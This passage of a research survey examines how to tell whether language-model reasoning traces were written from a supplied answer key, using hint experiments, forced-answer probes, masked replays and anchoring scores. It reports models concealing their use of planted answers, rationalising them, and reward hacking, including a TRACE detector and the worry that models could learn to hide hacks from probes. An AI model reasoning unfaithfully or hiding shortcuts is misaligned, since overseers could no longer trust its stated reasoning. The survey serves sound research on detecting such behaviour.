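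Dhoot and colleagues saw similar variety within one family of models. They tested OLMo-3 at successive stages of its training on 100 multiple-choice questions, with a wrong answer planted in the metadata. After training on example responses, the model followed the planted answer 19% of the time and often described the conflict. In one trace, it reported a calculation that gave C, deferred to the metadata and concluded, "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After further training on pairs of better and worse responses, the rate fell to 15%, but the model was more likely to present the result as its own insight. In one trace from this stage, it inferred from a success rate in the metadata that the answer might be D, then found a new reading of the physics question that made D correct. A reader could recover the correct derivation of C by deleting the end of the first trace, whereas in the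 second the metadata changed the interpretation on which the whole argument depends.

Comparing the traces can narrow down where this happens. The reader looks for the first number or claim that differs between the run with no key and the run with the wrong key, ignoring differences in wording, which any change of prompt can cause. In the pencil example, that difference would be 170 in place of 168. The method depends on the two traces taking roughly the same route, and long traces often don't. It also examines only the trace written from the wrong key, while the developer wants to use the one written from the correct key, whose steps may be different.

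Zaman and Srivastava asked a related question: does a hint act through the written reasoning or around it? They used causal mediation analysis, which separates the two routes by swapping traces. Let $x$ be the question alone and $x_h$ the question with a hint. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the traces written from each, and $p_h(x, c)$ the probability of the hinted answer given question $x$ and trace $c$. For one question, the direct and indirect effects are

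$$\text{direct} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c).$$

The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability from adding the hint while keeping the old trace. The indirect effect is the change from swapping in the trace the model wrote when given the hint, while leaving the hint out. If the probability is initially 0.10, rises to 0.40 with only the hint added, and rises to 0.55 with only the trace swapped, the direct effect is 0.30 and the indirect effect is 0.45.

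For the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero in all three small models and all three datasets, so the hint influenced the answer through the reasoning even though the traces did not mention the professor. With the metadata hint, which states the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger, as expected if the trace mostly justified a choice already made. The labels on these traces are not fully reliable, because the model that checked for mentions of the hint caught only 31% of them. If the result holds, a trace that omits a hint can still help produce the answer. But the indirect effect is measured over the whole trace, so it does not identify which step carried the hint. A later section discusses how researchers can sometimes follow the hint's path inside the model.

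### Fixing the answer and changing the question

MATCHA (Misaligned Answer and Thought Chain) reverses the design. In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model state its answer first and write the reasoning afterwards. They kept the questions it answered correctly and looked for small changes to the question that would spoil the reasoning but leave the answer correct. The model explains an answer it chose itself, so no outside reference is involved.

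The main version of the method inserts random tokens into the question, equal to 20% of its length. It then replaces some of them with tokens that increase

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{opt}} = \mathcal{L}_c - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_a,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_c$ measures how far the model's predictions for the reasoning have moved from the original, $\mathcal{L}_a$ does the same for the text up to and including the answer, and $\lambda$ adjusts for their lengths. After five rounds, the model answers the altered question afresh. The attack succeeds if the answer is still correct and GPT-3.5-turbo judges the reasoning wrong.

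The attack's average success rate across two sets of arithmetic problems and one of commonsense questions ranged from 3.7% for Qwen2.5-7B to 13.7% for Llama-3-8B among the five models tested, counting only questions the model had originally answered correctly. A second version changes the numerical representation of the question instead of its words. Its highest success rate was 33.1%, for a small DeepSeek-R1 model on the commonsense questions.

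These numbers are weaker evidence of rationalisation than the paper's title suggests. The main version turned between 30% and 50% of the correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model, so the answers were not especially robust. Random tokens alone could also do much of the damage. On GSM8K, inserting them with no optimisation succeeded 10.0% of the time for Llama-3-8B, against 14.7% for the full method. The model also states its answer before any reasoning, so the reasoning cannot have produced that answer. The experiment therefore tests how stable an explanation is after the answer has been given, and cannot show that reasoning written before an answer is equally detached from it.

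One of the paper's examples looks more like confusion than rationalisation. Asked for the total of 9, 5 and 2 balloons, the model answers 16. Its reasoning treats "amps-bal", a fragment of the inserted text, as a fourth person with two balloons, and so reaches 18. It then notes that this conflicts with the 16 it has already given, a discrepancy that a model rationalising its answer would have hidden.

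### Rationalisation with no answer supplied

Counterfactual prompting uses the run without a key as the clean case, but a model can already prefer one answer in that run. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for such preferences using 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, for example whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. The correct answer is yes to one question in each pair and no to the other. They collected ten responses to each question and flagged a pair if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type.

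The share of pairs flagged was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly denied that a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, because the two are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, arguing that "south" means little for places so far apart.

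The researchers acknowledge that a change in wording may instead lead a model to recall different facts, and that honest reasoning from those facts could produce different answers. But they also found, much as Cox and colleagues did, that the lean was partly detectable before the reasoning began, which counts against this explanation. The rates were very low for the reasoning models of the time, so the problem may be rare in traces from stronger models. Where it does occur, the trace written without a key is itself a rationalisation. If the key matches the answer the model already favoured, the traces with and without it may be equally unsound, and comparing them will show no influence.

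## Experiments that take the reference answer away

Giving a model a wrong reference answer can show that it depends on that answer, but developers train on explanations written from correct ones. To test such an explanation, a researcher can remove the reference answer and see how much of the answer the explanation supplies by itself. The usual method is the forced-answer probe, which cuts the explanation short and makes the model answer immediately.

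Halfway through, the circular solution to the pencil problem already contains the words "With 18 remaining", so a model can copy the answer. The derived solution has only reached 168, so the model must still multiply and subtract. A researcher repeats the probe at several cuts and plots the pass rate, which is the share of correct forced answers, against the fraction of the text kept. If the curve rises early, the answer was available early. The main difficulty is telling whether the model found it in the text, in the prompt or in its own knowledge.

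### From early answering to TRACE

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues used the method, which they called early answering, to look for reasoning written after the conclusion was settled. Their prompts contained no planted answers. They had a model with 175 billion parameters write 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. They then cut each trace after each sentence in turn, made the model answer at that point, and recorded how often this answer matched the one it gave after the whole trace.

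The results varied widely between tests. On ARC Easy, which contains grade-school science questions, reading the trace changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, which contains algebra word problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. The area above each test's curve, which is zero if the trace never changed the answer, was 0.02 for ARC Easy and 0.44 for AQuA. The model's ability explains part of this variation. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one, probably because the larger model could more often answer without writing anything out. Lanham and colleagues warn that they had no independent record of the model's real reasoning to check the test against.

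*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses early answering to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns reward during training by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring. The method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation, where AUC is "area under the curve"), is based on the assumption that exploiting a flaw takes less effort than solving the problem, so a hacking model should be able to earn the reward from a small part of its trace. For mathematics problems, the researchers sample five forced answers at each cut and average the reward. A response's score is the area under the curve of average reward against the percentage of the trace kept. They flag the response if its score is higher than the model's average before training, when they assume the model was not yet hacking.

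In one experiment, each mathematics problem came after its correct answer, which was disguised as a problem number. The models learned to use the answer without mentioning it. Asked how many irregular triangles the corners of a cube can form, one model calculated 16 − 36 = −20, wrote that this was clearly wrong, and then "re-evaluated" the count as 24, the number in its prompt. Forcing the model to answer early in the trace exposed the shortcut, because it could already give 24.

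Wang and colleagues identified hacks by replacing the planted answer with a wrong one and checking whether the model then failed. They scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hacks that are flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. For a three-billion-parameter model trained with planted answers, TRACE came close to 1.0 in mathematics, while a language model reading the traces levelled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the language model reading the traces scored below 0.1. When only about a quarter of the training problems contained a planted answer, TRACE still rose above 0.8.

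These are strong results, but the researchers planted the flaws themselves and trained the models until the models exploited them. The researchers expect real flaws to be subtler, and they expect that penalising high scores during training would teach models to hack only at the end of a full trace, where the probe could not detect it.

### A key left in the prompt

TRACE leaves the planted answer in the prompt during the probe. This works for TRACE because the problem number is of little help to a model that has not learned to treat it as the answer. A tutor's private note, however, explicitly states that it contains the correct answer, so almost any model can copy it.

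Shen and colleagues showed that a test for answer leakage can be badly misleading if the answer key stays in the prompt. They cut their GSM8K explanations at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their length and took one forced answer at each point. With the key still in the prompt, the model answered correctly from the first 10% of its answer-conditioned explanations in 99.7% of cases, compared with 11.3% for explanations written without a key. Because the model could have taken the answer from the key, this gap doesn't show that the answer-conditioned explanations gave it away in their opening words.

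The researchers then removed the explanation. With only the question and the key, the model answered 998 of the 1,000 problems correctly, so the explanation could not have caused the high pass rate. Adding the complete explanation lowered the pass rate to 91.9%, and 80 explanations passed with 10% of their text but failed with all of it. Shen and colleagues note that an arithmetic error later in an explanation can override the answer the model would have given earlier.

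A hint in the prompt can also make individual steps matter less. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compared responses to 100 questions with and without a hint that suggested an answer. At least one step affected the answer in 58% of responses without the hint, but in only 15% of responses with it. The size of this effect probably depends on how plainly the prompt gives the answer. Zaman and Srivastava studied cases where the model had adopted the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They replaced the whole trace with three dots and left the hint in the prompt. When the hint consisted of black squares, Llama-3.2-3B changed its answer about 60% of the time, so its answer often depended on the trace as well as the hint.

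### Replaying the same text without the key

Shen and colleagues ran a masked replay to find out what the explanation itself contributes. They took each explanation written from the correct key, cut it at the same points, and placed the fragments after the question alone, without the key. The model, text and settings stayed the same, so any change in the forced answers came from removing the key.

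Cutting the explanations to their first tenth lowered the pass rate from 99.7% to 12.6%, close to the 11.3% for answer-blind explanations cut the same way. The model solved 11.6% of the problems with neither an answer key nor an explanation, so the first tenth of either kind of explanation gave it almost no help.

The researchers summarise each curve by its area. If $f_1, \ldots, f_m$ are the cuts, as fractions of the text, and $p_j$ is the pass rate at cut $f_j$, the area is

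$$A = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=2}^{m} (p_{j-1}+p_j)\,(f_j-f_{j-1}).$$

Each term is the width of one interval multiplied by the average pass rate at its two ends. Because the first cut is at 0.10, the largest possible area is 0.90. In one of the paper's examples, a problem about soil for flowers, the answer is 3. The table gives the forced answers at each cut.

| Explanation and prompt | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
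|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written and probed without the key | 10 | 12 | 11 | 9 | **3** | 0.125 |
| Written from the key, key visible | **3** | **3** | **3** | **3** | **3** | 0.900 |
| Written from the key, key masked | 6 | 10 | 14 | **3** | **3** | 0.375 |

Each cut has one forced answer, so each $p_j$ is either 0 or 1. In the top row, only the last interval contributes, giving 0.25 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.125. In the middle row, every interval has an average of 1, so the area equals the full width, 0.900. In the bottom row, the intervals from 50% to 75% and from 75% to 100% contribute 0.125 and 0.250, for a total of 0.375.

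Let $A^{\text{vis}}$ and $A^{\text{mask}}$ be the areas for an answer-conditioned explanation with the key visible and masked, and $A^{Q}$ the area for the answer-blind explanation of the same problem. Adding and subtracting $A^{\text{mask}}$ splits the total difference into two parts:

$$A^{\text{vis}} - A^{Q} = \underbrace{(A^{\text{vis}} - A^{\text{mask}})}_{\Delta_{\text{context}}} + \underbrace{(A^{\text{mask}} - A^{Q})}_{\Delta_{\text{prefix}}}.$$

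The context difference $\Delta_{\text{context}}$ compares the same text under two prompts to measure the effect of keeping the key in the prompt. In the flower problem, it is 0.900 − 0.375 = 0.525. The prefix difference $\Delta_{\text{prefix}}$, which is 0.375 − 0.125 = 0.250 in that problem, measures how much earlier the answer-conditioned text makes the answer available by comparing two texts under the same prompt.

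This problem has an unusually large prefix difference. Over all 1,000 problems, the average total difference was 0.551, with 0.530 from the context and only 0.021 from the prefix. About 96% of the apparent evidence against the explanations therefore came from leaving the key in the prompt. Masking the key lowered the median area from 0.900 to 0.375, the same as the median for answer-blind explanations. With the key masked, the answer-conditioned explanation had the larger area on 283 problems, the smaller area on 216 and the same area on 501. A difference as large as the one in the flower problem can therefore arise simply because two explanations of the same problem take different routes, so it is weak evidence of leakage in any single explanation.

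Even the remaining 0.021 is mostly unrelated to early disclosure. The complete answer-conditioned explanations passed 89.6% of the time and the complete answer-blind ones 78.4%. The last cut has a weight of 0.125 in the area formula, so this gap accounts for 0.014, or about two-thirds of the average prefix difference. Having the correct key made more explanations end correctly, and a model that reads a correct ending usually repeats it. On the 746 problems where both explanations ended correctly, the average prefix difference was −0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.020 to 0.003. A correctness filter would keep both explanations in these pairs, and the masked probe showed no sign that the answer-conditioned ones revealed the answer earlier.

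The prefix difference has the same form as the indirect effect that Zaman and Srivastava measured, since both swap the text while leaving the reference out of the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava found a clear effect and Shen and colleagues found almost none, probably because the supplied answers differed. Zaman and Srivastava's hints named an option the model had not chosen, so the text had to move the model away from its own answer. A correct key often matches the answer the model would reach from the question alone, which leaves less for the text to change. Zaman and Srivastava also used complete traces, whereas the area mostly weights partial ones.

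Shen and colleagues' result comes from one three-billion-parameter model and short whole-number answers. Their key contained only the final number, while a developer may supply a worked solution with much more for the model to copy. Another model might also extract more from the same fragments (a later section covers tests with other readers). Because a forced answer is either right or wrong, the probe misses fragments that make the correct answer more likely without making it the model's choice. Measures based on token probabilities, which the next section explains, can detect such changes.

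### Early answers that do not come from the text

A masked probe removes the reference answer from the prompt but cannot remove what the model already knows. If a model can answer from the question alone, it passes wherever the explanation is cut, and the curve doesn't show whether the text helped. Researchers therefore need a probe at 0%, with no explanation, to measure how much the text could improve the score. Shen and colleagues' model solved only 11.6% of the problems this way, which left plenty of room for improvement. A stronger model would leave much less on the same problems.

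Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, measured how often models answer correctly before the answer has appeared in the trace. Let $a(r)$ be the share of problems a model solves from the first fraction $r$ of its trace. Let $g(r)$ be the share of those solved problems for which the visible text already contains the correct answer. The researchers calculate

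$$\int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1-g(r)\bigr)\,dr,$$

which is the part of the area under the accuracy curve that the model earns before its trace states the answer.

One study tested models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, with no reference answer in the prompt. On grade-school problems in English, the 32-billion-parameter model had a total area of 0.75, of which 0.53 came before the answer appeared. On AIME problems, the total was 0.18, with 0.06 before the answer appeared. Early correct answers are common on easy problems even when there is nothing to copy, and rare on hard ones. This makes hard problems better for detecting leakage, because an early correct answer on them is more surprising.

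Liu and colleagues call these early successes latent reasoning, meaning computation that the model does not write out. That label is too broad, because the written text may already contain most of the solution. If the derived pencil solution stops after "150", the number 18 has not appeared, but only the subtraction remains. The models may also have memorized some of the answers. The researchers took grade-school problems that the models had solved without a reasoning trace and changed one number in each to make the old answer wrong. Without a trace, the 32-billion-parameter model still gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts on 32% of the English problems. This figure somewhat overstates the role of memory, because about a tenth of the changes left the answer the same.

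Other models write the answer early without being shown it. Nemotron-32B, trained by reinforcement learning, had an area of 0.88 on the same English problems, but only 0.11 came before the answer appeared. It often stated the correct answer within about the first 20% of its steps and then continued checking. Its curve would rise early even without an answer key, so only a comparison with its own answer-blind traces could show leakage.

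Early answers are even more common on multiple-choice questions. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence in traces from six model configurations. The answer given before any reasoning never changed in 50% to 68% of traces on multiple-choice questions, compared with 8% to 31% on numerical problems. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's immediate answer to forecasting questions matched its usual answer 67% of the time.

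How early forced answers become accurate depends on difficulty as well as format. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) probed DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two multiple-choice tests. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recalling facts, forced answers were highly accurate from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, their accuracy started near chance and improved gradually over the trace.

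A single forced answer can also be unstable. Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed about seven times per trace on average on numerical problems, but only 1.6 times after they discarded brief reversals. A probe with five cuts can easily land on one of those reversals. This matters little when researchers average over a thousand traces, but it makes the curve for a single trace unreliable.

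Forcing a model to answer immediately can itself make it fail. Models rarely stop in the middle of their reasoning to answer, so the situation is unfamiliar. Boppana and colleagues found that smaller models' forced answers lagged behind predictions made from the models' internal activity, and suggest this unfamiliarity as a possible cause. A wrong forced answer therefore doesn't prove that the fragment lacked the information.

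A pass near the end of a trace can be equally misleading. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. Models with three to seven billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, and a 32-billion-parameter model did so in about 1%. For small models, passing on the complete text may therefore show only that the text states the answer, and the circular pencil solution would pass as easily as the derived one.

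### What an unremarkable masked curve leaves open

If the masked curve for a set of answer-conditioned traces closely follows the answer-blind curve on problems the model cannot solve immediately, that is good evidence that the traces, as a group, do not reveal the answer early. But the reference answer may still have determined which steps the model wrote.

A question might say that Ana has 12 marbles and Ben has half as many again, then ask how many Ben has. Without the reference answer, a model might misread "half as many again" as "half as many" and answer 6. If it is given the reference answer of 18, it can reject that reading and write that Ben has 12 + 6 = 18 marbles. This text reveals no more than that of a solver who understood the phrase unaided, so the masked curves would look alike, even though the model would not have written this solution without the reference answer.

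Comparing only pairs in which both explanations are correct makes such cases harder to find. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, it excludes the 145 problems that the model answered correctly only with the key, where the key made the clearest difference. Their wrong-key test, described in the previous section, confirms that a key can change the conclusion.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a different replay that can detect whether a hint influenced the model's choice of steps. They chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a professor's opinion, made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They moved the trace into a prompt without the hint, cut it off after each sentence in turn, and let the model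 continue reasoning 100 times from each cut instead of forcing it to answer there.

The share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually as Macar and colleagues kept more of the trace, with no single sentence responsible. The hint seems to have affected many small decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. The researchers selected questions on which the hint worked, so the experiment shows that this kind of influence exists but not how common it is.

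Forced answers can miss this influence because a sentence can steer later reasoning without making the answer available immediately. *Thought Anchors* (2025) also generated new continuations from points within a trace, and found that sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty affected the outcome more than sentences that calculated or recalled facts. A sentence such as "try working backwards from the total" may not help the model answer immediately, but it can determine the rest of the solution. If the reference answer prompted that choice of approach, continuing the trace may reveal its influence even when the masked forced-answer curve looks ordinary.

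## Measuring answer dependence from token probabilities

A model's token probabilities can show that a fragment raises the probability of the correct answer from 6% to 30%, a change that a forced answer would not reveal. Researchers can also make the reverse comparison, measuring whether seeing the answer makes the trace easier to predict. Peng and colleagues use both comparisons, along with a word count, to measure what they call anchoring, which is how much a trace depends on the answer its writer was given.

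### Three measures of anchoring

Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive vocabulary that also appears in the trace. The calculation ignores common words such as "the" and any word that the question already supplied. It weights the rest by rarity, so a match on "chlorophyll" counts for more than a match on "light". If $W$ is the set of remaining answer words, $n_R(w)$ and $n_A(w)$ are the number of times word $w$ occurs in the trace and the answer, and $\mathrm{idf}(w)$ is its rarity weight, then

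$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\sum_{w \in W} \mathrm{idf}(w)\,\min(n_R(w), n_A(w))}{\sum_{w \in W} \mathrm{idf}(w)\,n_A(w)}.$$

Suppose the question is why leaves look green, the answer is "chlorophyll absorbs red light", and the four words have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. A trace that uses only "chlorophyll" and "light" scores (4 + 1)/10 = 0.5. Someone who knows some botany would probably use both words without having seen the answer.

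Trajectory anchoring measures how much the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about what to write next. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is 0 bits when one token is certain and 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely. The researchers take a finished trace, stop at token $t$, and compute the entropy $H$ of the next token twice, with and without the answer in the prompt. If $R_{<t}$ is the trace up to that point and $T$ is its length,

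$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[H(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t}) - H(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\bigr].$$

Doing this at every token takes a lot of compute, so Peng and colleagues sample five points, at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the trace. If the answer narrows the next token from four equally likely options to two equally likely options at the first point, the entropy drops by 1 bit. If it then drops by 0.5 bits at the second point and not at all at the other three, the score is the average drop, 1.5/5 = 0.3.

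Entropy measures how concentrated a model's token probabilities are, regardless of which token is most likely. After "Seven boxes of 24 hold", a model might give 95% probability to 168 without an answer key and 95% to 170 when the key is 20. The entropy could be the same in both cases, even though the key changed the arithmetic.

Probabilistic anchoring runs in the other direction, from the trace to the answer. The surprisal of an answer is $-\log_2$ of its probability, so an answer with probability 1/16 has a surprisal of 4 bits. If reading the trace raises that probability to 1/2, the surprisal falls to 1 bit, and the trace has removed 3/4 of it. Writing $\ell(A \mid C)$ for the average $\log_2$ probability of the answer's tokens in context $C$,

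$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{prob}} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\ell(A \mid Q, R) - \ell(A \mid Q)}{-\ell(A \mid Q)}\right),$$

where the clip turns negative values into 0. The reference answer is absent from the prompt, so this resembles the masked replay of the previous section with a graded score in place of pass or fail. It also has the same weakness on complete traces, since the derived and circular pencil solutions would both score close to 1.

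### Controls and zones

It is hard to tell whether a raw score such as 0.3 is high, so Peng and colleagues built four sets of control texts and plotted them with trajectory anchoring on one axis and probabilistic anchoring on the other. Each set represents one quarter of the plot, which they call a zone.

| Control text | Intended trajectory anchoring | Intended probabilistic anchoring | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
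| The model's reasoning from the question alone | Low | Low | Reason |
| An answer-blind trace, padding, then a jumbled list of terms from the answer | Low | High | Encode |
| The answer with most of its content words replaced by placeholders | High | Low | Monitor |
| The answer itself, in place of any reasoning | High | High | Copy |

The redacted answer shows how the two scores can differ. It keeps the answer's small words and punctuation in order, so a model that can see the full answer can predict each next token. But a reader who sees only the placeholders learns little about the answer.

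Peng and colleagues report most results on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 is the mean of the answer-blind traces, 50 is the median of the four prompting methods they compare, and 100 is any value at least twice as far from the blind mean as that median. The zones meet at 50 on each axis, so a trace in the Reason zone, which the paper calls authentic reasoning, is less anchored than a typical answer-conditioned trace but need not resemble an answer-blind one. In raw units, the boundary is an entropy drop of 0.331 and a surprisal share of 5.58%, while the answer-blind means are 0.023 and 0.26%. A trace can therefore have fourteen times the blind entropy drop and over twenty times the blind surprisal share and still fall in the Reason zone.

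When probabilities were computed with Qwen3-8B, the control text built to represent Encode scored 70 for trajectory anchoring and 100 for probabilistic anchoring, which puts it in the Copy zone. The distinction between the Encode and Copy zones therefore deserves little weight, at least for that model.

### Hiding the answer and planning from a skeleton

The main experiment used questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies. For each question, Qwen3-Max wrote several replies, scored them and merged the best parts over repeated rounds. The resulting reply, usually a long open-ended text, served as the "answer". Qwen3-4B-Thinking was then given this reply and wrote reasoning traces under four kinds of prompt.

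The neutral prompt asked for a full explanation. The suppression prompt added an instruction, repeated three times, not to state or hint at the solution in the explanation. A stronger version threatened severe punishment "by the Almighty Ruler" for any leak. The fourth method, Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning, has the model write a plan before the trace. Each line of the plan has one of eight tags, such as PLAN, INFR (inference) or BTRK (backtrack), and names an operation without its result, for example "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the trace from the plan, with the answer still in the prompt.

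| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | Reason | Encode | Monitor | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 38.0% | 19.8% | 26.9% | 15.3% |
| Suppression | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 36.7% | 16.8% | 29.7% | 16.8% |
| Suppression with threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 36.1% | 17.3% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| Skeleton | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 54.8% | 16.3% | 18.2% | 10.7% |

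Telling the model to hide the answer barely changed the vocabulary and, by the trajectory measure, made the trace somewhat more dependent on the answer. The raw entropy drop rose about 10%, from 0.315 to 0.347. The Reason share fell from 38.0% to 36.7%, but this change is too small to interpret because, with about 5,000 traces per prompt, two samples from the same source would often differ by about a point by chance.

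The skeleton had a much larger effect. It reduced the raw entropy drop by 28%, to 0.228, and the share of surprisal removed from 5.8% to 4.6%. Chance cannot explain a rise of 16.8 points in the Reason share. But the traces remained closer to the neutral ones than to the answer-blind ones on both measures, and their entropy drop was still about ten times the blind mean. (How these traces affect the models trained on them is a matter for a later section.)

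A vague trace could also score low on all three measures because it contains little information. Peng and colleagues checked for this by having a language model judge whether each trace still addressed the same request, took the same stance and aimed at the same kind of reply. The skeleton traces passed 98.9% of the time, compared with 99.4% to 99.6% for traces from the other prompts. This rules out off-topic traces, but a trace with little detail could still pass.

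Measuring the answer's probability at several points in the trace gives a graded version of the previous section's curves and qualifies them. The skeleton reduced the information about the answer in the later part of the trace but slightly increased it at the start. After the first tenth, the skeleton traces had raised the answer's log-probability by 0.035 bits per token, compared with 0.018 for the neutral traces. By the end, the increases were 0.111 bits for the skeleton traces and 0.141 for the neutral ones.

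The raw surprisal shares are so small because the answers are long. Much of the surprisal in a long reply comes from its wording, which no trace needs to predict. A small share can still be a lot of information. In a reply of 500 tokens, 0.141 bits per token adds up to about 70 bits, while identifying one AIME answer among the integers from 0 to 999 takes only 10. When the answer is short, such as 18, any complete trace that ends by stating it removes nearly all of the surprisal. These scores should therefore not be applied to mathematics problems, and lexical anchoring has little meaning when the whole answer is one number.

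Peng and colleagues explain the suppression result by analogy with ironic process theory, which the psychologist Daniel Wegner set out in 1994. People told not to think of a white bear have to keep checking whether they are thinking of one, which keeps the bear in mind. A model told to hide an answer may likewise have to keep track of it. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and leaves three predictions about suppressed traces for future work to test: the model should attend more to the answer while writing, its internal activity should reveal the answer more clearly, and altering that activity should have a larger effect on the text.

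The evidence for the hypothesis so far is thin. Adding the threat raised trajectory anchoring by only 0.2 points, although a stronger prohibition should presumably require more monitoring. When Qwen3-8B supplied the probabilities, suppression raised the score by 1.2 points instead of 5.0, and the Reason share rose from 37.6% to 38.9%. A simpler possible explanation is that a model that avoids stating a forbidden answer may produce allusions that are hard to predict without the answer but easy to predict with it, whether or not it monitors anything.

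### A good derivation also scores as dependent

All these scores rest on the idea that a trace tied closely to the answer is suspect. Probability theory shows why that idea runs into trouble. The joint probability of a trace and an answer, given the question, can be split in two ways:

$$P(R \mid Q)\,P(A \mid Q, R) = P(A \mid Q)\,P(R \mid Q, A).$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives a form of Bayes' rule:

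$$\log P(R \mid Q, A) - \log P(R \mid Q) = \log P(A \mid Q, R) - \log P(A \mid Q).$$

The left side is the increase in the trace's log-probability when the answer is known. The right side is the increase in the answer's log-probability when the trace is known. If a trace raises the probability of 18 from 1/16 to 1/2, both sides equal 3 bits, and the trace is eight times as probable given the answer as without it. The equation doesn't account for how the trace was written, so a derivation written without seeing the answer and a rationalisation of an answer copied from a key get the same score if they make 18 equally probable.

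Trajectory anchoring does not escape this by looking at entropy along the way. Suppose the entropy drops are summed over a whole trace, and then averaged over traces and answers that follow a single consistent probability distribution. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Delta H_t\right] = I(A; R \mid Q) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(A \mid Q, R)}{P(A \mid Q)}\right],$$

where $\Delta H_t$ is the drop at token $t$ and $I$ is the mutual information, the amount that the trace and the answer reveal about each other. Peng and colleagues describe trajectory anchoring as the influence of the answer on the trace and probabilistic anchoring as the information the trace gives about the answer. Under ideal conditions, both average out to the same quantity before one is divided by the length of the trace and the other by the surprisal of the answer. Good reasoning should contain plenty of it,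 since the purpose of reasoning is to make the right answer more probable.

Some researchers accordingly treat the same quantity as a mark of quality. *RAVR* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that rewards a trace for raising the probability of the reference answer, much as Cetin and colleagues' method does. The paper proves that conditioning on the answer favours traces that make it more likely. Suppose half of a model's answer-blind traces lead to the right answer 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. Conditioning on the right answer reweights the two halves to 90% and 10% of the total, by Bayes' rule, and the average success rate becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Peng and colleagues would interpret the preference for the better half as anchoring.

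### Rejection sampling conditions on the answer too

As the first section noted, ideal conditioning on the answer gives $P_{\text{kept}}$, the distribution of answer-blind traces that pass a correctness filter. Collecting traces this way is called rejection sampling. By Bayes' rule, a trace's log-ratio equals $\log_2 \frac{P(A \mid Q, R)}{P(A \mid Q)}$. If traces include their final answers, the numerator is 1 for a correct trace and the denominator is the success rate $Z$, so every correct trace scores $\log_2(1/Z)$. That is 4 bits on a problem the model solves one time in sixteen, and 0.09 bits on one it solves fifteen times in sixteen. The model never saw an answer in either case, so the difference comes entirely from the problems' difficulty. A fixed threshold would therefore flag correct answer-blind traces on hard problems while passing those on easy ones.

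Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* that fine-tuning on filtered traces moves a student towards the same distribution, the true posterior, which Bayes' rule assigns to traces once the answer is known. They distinguish it from the distribution of traces from a model given an answer hint in its prompt, which they warn can collapse into shortcuts such as "directly leaking answer tokens into the thinking trace". To bring the hinted model closer to the true posterior, they train it on traces written without seeing the answer, giving more weight to those that more often lead to a correct answer. *RAVR*'s proof also concerns the true posterior, so it does not guarantee that a model prompted with the answer will write better traces.

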